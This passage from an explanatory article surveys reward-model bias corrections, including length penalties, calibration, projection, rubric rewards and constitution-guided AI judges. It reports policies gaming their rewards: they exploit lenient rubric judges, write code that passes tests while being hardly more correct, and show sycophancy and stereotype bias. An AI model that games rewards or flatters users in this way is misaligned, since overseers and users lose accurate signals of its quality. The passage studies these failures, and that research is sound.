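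The training results are better evidence. When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B against a corrected reward model, its answers averaged 285 words, compared with 331 under the original. Claude Sonnet 5, as judge, found the answers less verbose and less sycophantic, and rated their quality 4.53 out of 10, compared with 4.29 under the original. A Llama policy also became less verbose and less sycophantic, with no change in quality. So a correction can still work when a policy is trained against the reward model, and can reduce more than one bias at once. The researchers did not report whether the policies became more confident or less accurate, which matters given the results of another experiment.

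### Why fixed test answers can't certify a correction

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue that removing one bias from a reward model can push a policy towards another. Developers usually check a correction on a fixed set of answers, but training changes the answers the policy writes. The effect of a correction therefore depends on how features correlate in the policy's own answers.

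In a simplified version of their proof, a reward model adds up an answer's length $\ell$, confidence $c$ and quality $q$, so that $r = \ell + c + q$. Only quality really matters. The correction removes length, leaving $c + q$. Suppose that the starting model's answers follow a normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 1 for each feature and no correlation between confidence and quality. Weighting answers by $e^{r/\beta}$ then shifts the average of each feature by its covariance with the score, divided by $\beta$. Removing length from the score therefore changes the policy's average confidence and quality by

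$$-\frac{\rho_{\ell c}}{\beta} \qquad \text{and} \qquad -\frac{\rho_{\ell q}}{\beta}$$

where $\rho_{\ell c}$ and $\rho_{\ell q}$ are the correlations of length with confidence and with quality among the starting model's answers.

Removing the reward for length improves quality if that model's longer answers tend to be worse, and lowers it if they tend to be better. It also makes the policy more confident if the longer answers tend to be less confident, perhaps because hedges add words.

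These correlations need not appear in the test data, which may come from other models. Lamparth and colleagues construct four starting models with the same reward model, correction and test data. The correction improves quality in two of them and lowers it in the other two, and in one model of each pair it also shifts confidence. Any measure computed from the test data therefore gives the same result in all four cases, even if it uses every answer's true quality.

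Ranking tests also don't detect changes of scale, and a correction usually changes how spread out the scores are. Doubling every score leaves the ranking unchanged but has the same effect on the ideal policy as halving $\beta$.

The proof shows only that such cases can exist, so a fixed test may still be a useful guide in practice. If the test answers come from the starting model, developers can reweight them by $e^{r/\beta}$ to estimate the effect of training. This estimate becomes unreliable when the trained model mostly writes answers that the starting model rarely gives.

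The remedy is to optimise against the reward both with and without the correction, then compare the resulting answers for true quality and for features such as length, confidence and sycophancy. The comparison can rule out only the side effects that someone measures, and it too requires a standard of quality that doesn't come from the reward model.

### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues then showed substitution in real training. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against Skywork-Llama-8B, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points from the score for every 100 tokens, and repeated each run four times.

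| | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open questions) | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, and sycophancy did not change reliably. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy unchanged, so the penalty must have caused the changes in both.

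It is less clear how the penalty caused these changes. Dropping a hedge is an easy way to save words, and reward models tend to give hedged answers lower scores, which would explain the rise in confidence. But confidence rose by only four points while accuracy fell by 15, so most of the damage may have come directly from the pressure to be brief, for instance if the model no longer recalled related facts before answering. The penalty was also severe, and Skywork-Llama-8B already gave lower scores to wordy maths solutions. The experiment gives strong reason to be wary of crude penalties, but it is weaker evidence about corrections that researchers fit to a measured bias.

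The researchers therefore also re-tested Huang's calibration and the projection method, which some of them had helped to develop, by using five corrected reward models to choose among answers to the same prompt. On everyday instructions, calibration reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04 across all the answers together. But among answers to the same prompt, all four newer reward models now favoured shorter answers, and for three of them this preference was stronger than their original preference for or against length. On maths problems, calibration left the same four with a stronger preference for length than before, and the accuracy of one reward model's choices fell by 3.6 points.

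The arbitrary zero point of reward scores helps explain this. Scores on different prompts aren't comparable, but calibration averages over all of them. If the prompts that get long answers happen to have high scores overall, the fitted curve includes that difference as if it were a reward for length, and calibration subtracts too much from the long answers to every prompt. This may also be why FsfairX overcorrected on RM-Bench.

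The projection did better in tests by Fein and colleagues with 64 candidates per prompt, bringing the correlation within prompts closer to zero and raising average accuracy on maths from 62.1% to 62.8%. For everyday instructions, they built new directions from similar prompts instead of reusing the ones from maths, and length-adjusted win rates improved for four of the five reward models.

Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published corrections and found none with enough evidence to rule out substitution, in which a new bias replaces the old one. Five of the corrections, including calibration and projection in the team's own re-test, lowered true quality in at least one setting. Twelve others improved the trained policy by some measure of quality, but the studies tracked too few other features to rule out a new bias.

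Among 14,375 answers that eight language models gave to Reddit users whom other users had judged to be at fault, those that endorsed the user's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the rest. A reward for brevity could therefore favour endorsement, although sycophancy didn't rise in the length-penalty experiment.

### Rubrics, AI judges and automatic checks

Developers can also replace the raters' choices with another source of rewards. For maths and programming, a program can compare the final answer with a known solution or run the code against tests. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It needs no model of what people like, but *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) notes that it depends on having a correct answer to check against. A program can check only what its tests cover. The policies that Wen's team trained to pass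 two simple tests wrote programs that were more convincing but hardly more correct.

For open-ended tasks, developers increasingly write a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes the common method, in which an AI judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. A rubric for medical advice might ask whether the answer names the main warning signs and tells the patient when to see a doctor. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such rewards as widely used in high-stakes tasks.

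An AI judge can also use general written principles to choose between whole answers. Anthropic trains Claude using a new constitution, published in January 2026, that sets out how the model should behave and why. People still write the principles, but they no longer have to compare every pair of answers.

A policy can exploit a rubric too. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the judge used in training with a panel of three stronger judges on medical and scientific questions. With a weak training judge, rewards rose a great deal, but the panel's scores did not rise as much. The weak judge gave credit for partly met criteria, for points the answer only implied, and for loosely related material.

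A stronger judge reduced these mistakes but didn't solve the problem. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without it preferred those of the model before training. The rubric had left out faults that mattered. This disagreement shows that answers can score high on a rubric without winning general approval. It doesn't prove that the answers got worse, because the judges without a rubric are also AI models with their own biases.

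*Rubric Dropout* proposes leaving out a random selection of the rubric's criteria at each training step, so that the policy can't rely on satisfying a fixed list. This makes the rubric harder to exploit, but the policy still isn't penalized for faults that none of the criteria cover.

### The judge's own preferences

In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) developed a way to see what an AI judge rewards when it follows a constitution. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to turn Claude's constitution into 329 separately scored criteria, and used 89 of them in their experiments. Three language models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B, each ranked a set of answers using the constitution as a guide, and scored the same answers on the criteria. The researchers then fitted a weight to each criterion so that the weighted total predicted the rankings.

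The judge scored sycophancy by checking whether an answer differed in substance from new answers to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed. This separates sycophancy from sincere agreement, which a judge can't do by reading only one answer.

The constitution discourages sycophancy, yet sycophancy had a positive weight in Gemma's rankings. Its weight was close to zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. A single weight is hard to interpret when the formula includes dozens of related criteria, and one model out of three doesn't establish a general rule. But a written principle doesn't guarantee that a judge will apply it. Gemma's preference most likely came from its earlier training, which may have included human feedback. If so, the raters' preference for agreement had passed from the reward model to the judge. The preference can even become stronger in a judge, since the AI judges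 tested by Bharadwaj and colleagues favoured sycophantic answers more often than people did.

This reward model, unlike an ordinary one, made the problem visible and easy to change. Gaebler and colleagues replaced the fitted weight with a penalty, selected the highest-scoring answers and trained each language model to imitate them. The task was to rate poems and maths solutions from 1 to 5 after the user said whether they liked each one. The larger the penalty, the less the ratings depended on the user's opinion, including for arguments, which were not used in training. Some dependence remained, partly because the judge made mistakes. If it gives a flattering answer a low sycophancy score, even a large penalty won't stop that answer from being selected.

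A rubric can also block a bias if none of its criteria can express it. The researchers altered preference labels so that they increasingly favoured jobs that match gender stereotypes. Policies trained with ordinary reward models picked up the bias, which spread from job advice to film recommendations, while policies trained with the rubric changed little. One of the rubric's criteria measures whether an answer treats men and women differently, but none records which benefits, so the formula could not directly reward stereotypes.

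These experiments chose answers from fixed sets and did not train a policy to maximise the score, so they don't show how well the rubric would work under strong optimisation. Gaebler and colleagues warn that a policy might then exploit behaviour that the rubric doesn't cover.

They also showed that whoever sets the weights can shift a model's politics. By rewarding conservative arguments more and liberal ones less, or the reverse, they moved the three models across a range of political positions about as wide as that of existing chatbots. The models also shifted on political topics that were absent from the training data. A pooled reward model gets such a leaning from whichever raters the developer happened to hire, whereas a few people can choose a rubric's leaning deliberately, and anyone who can read the weights can see what they chose.
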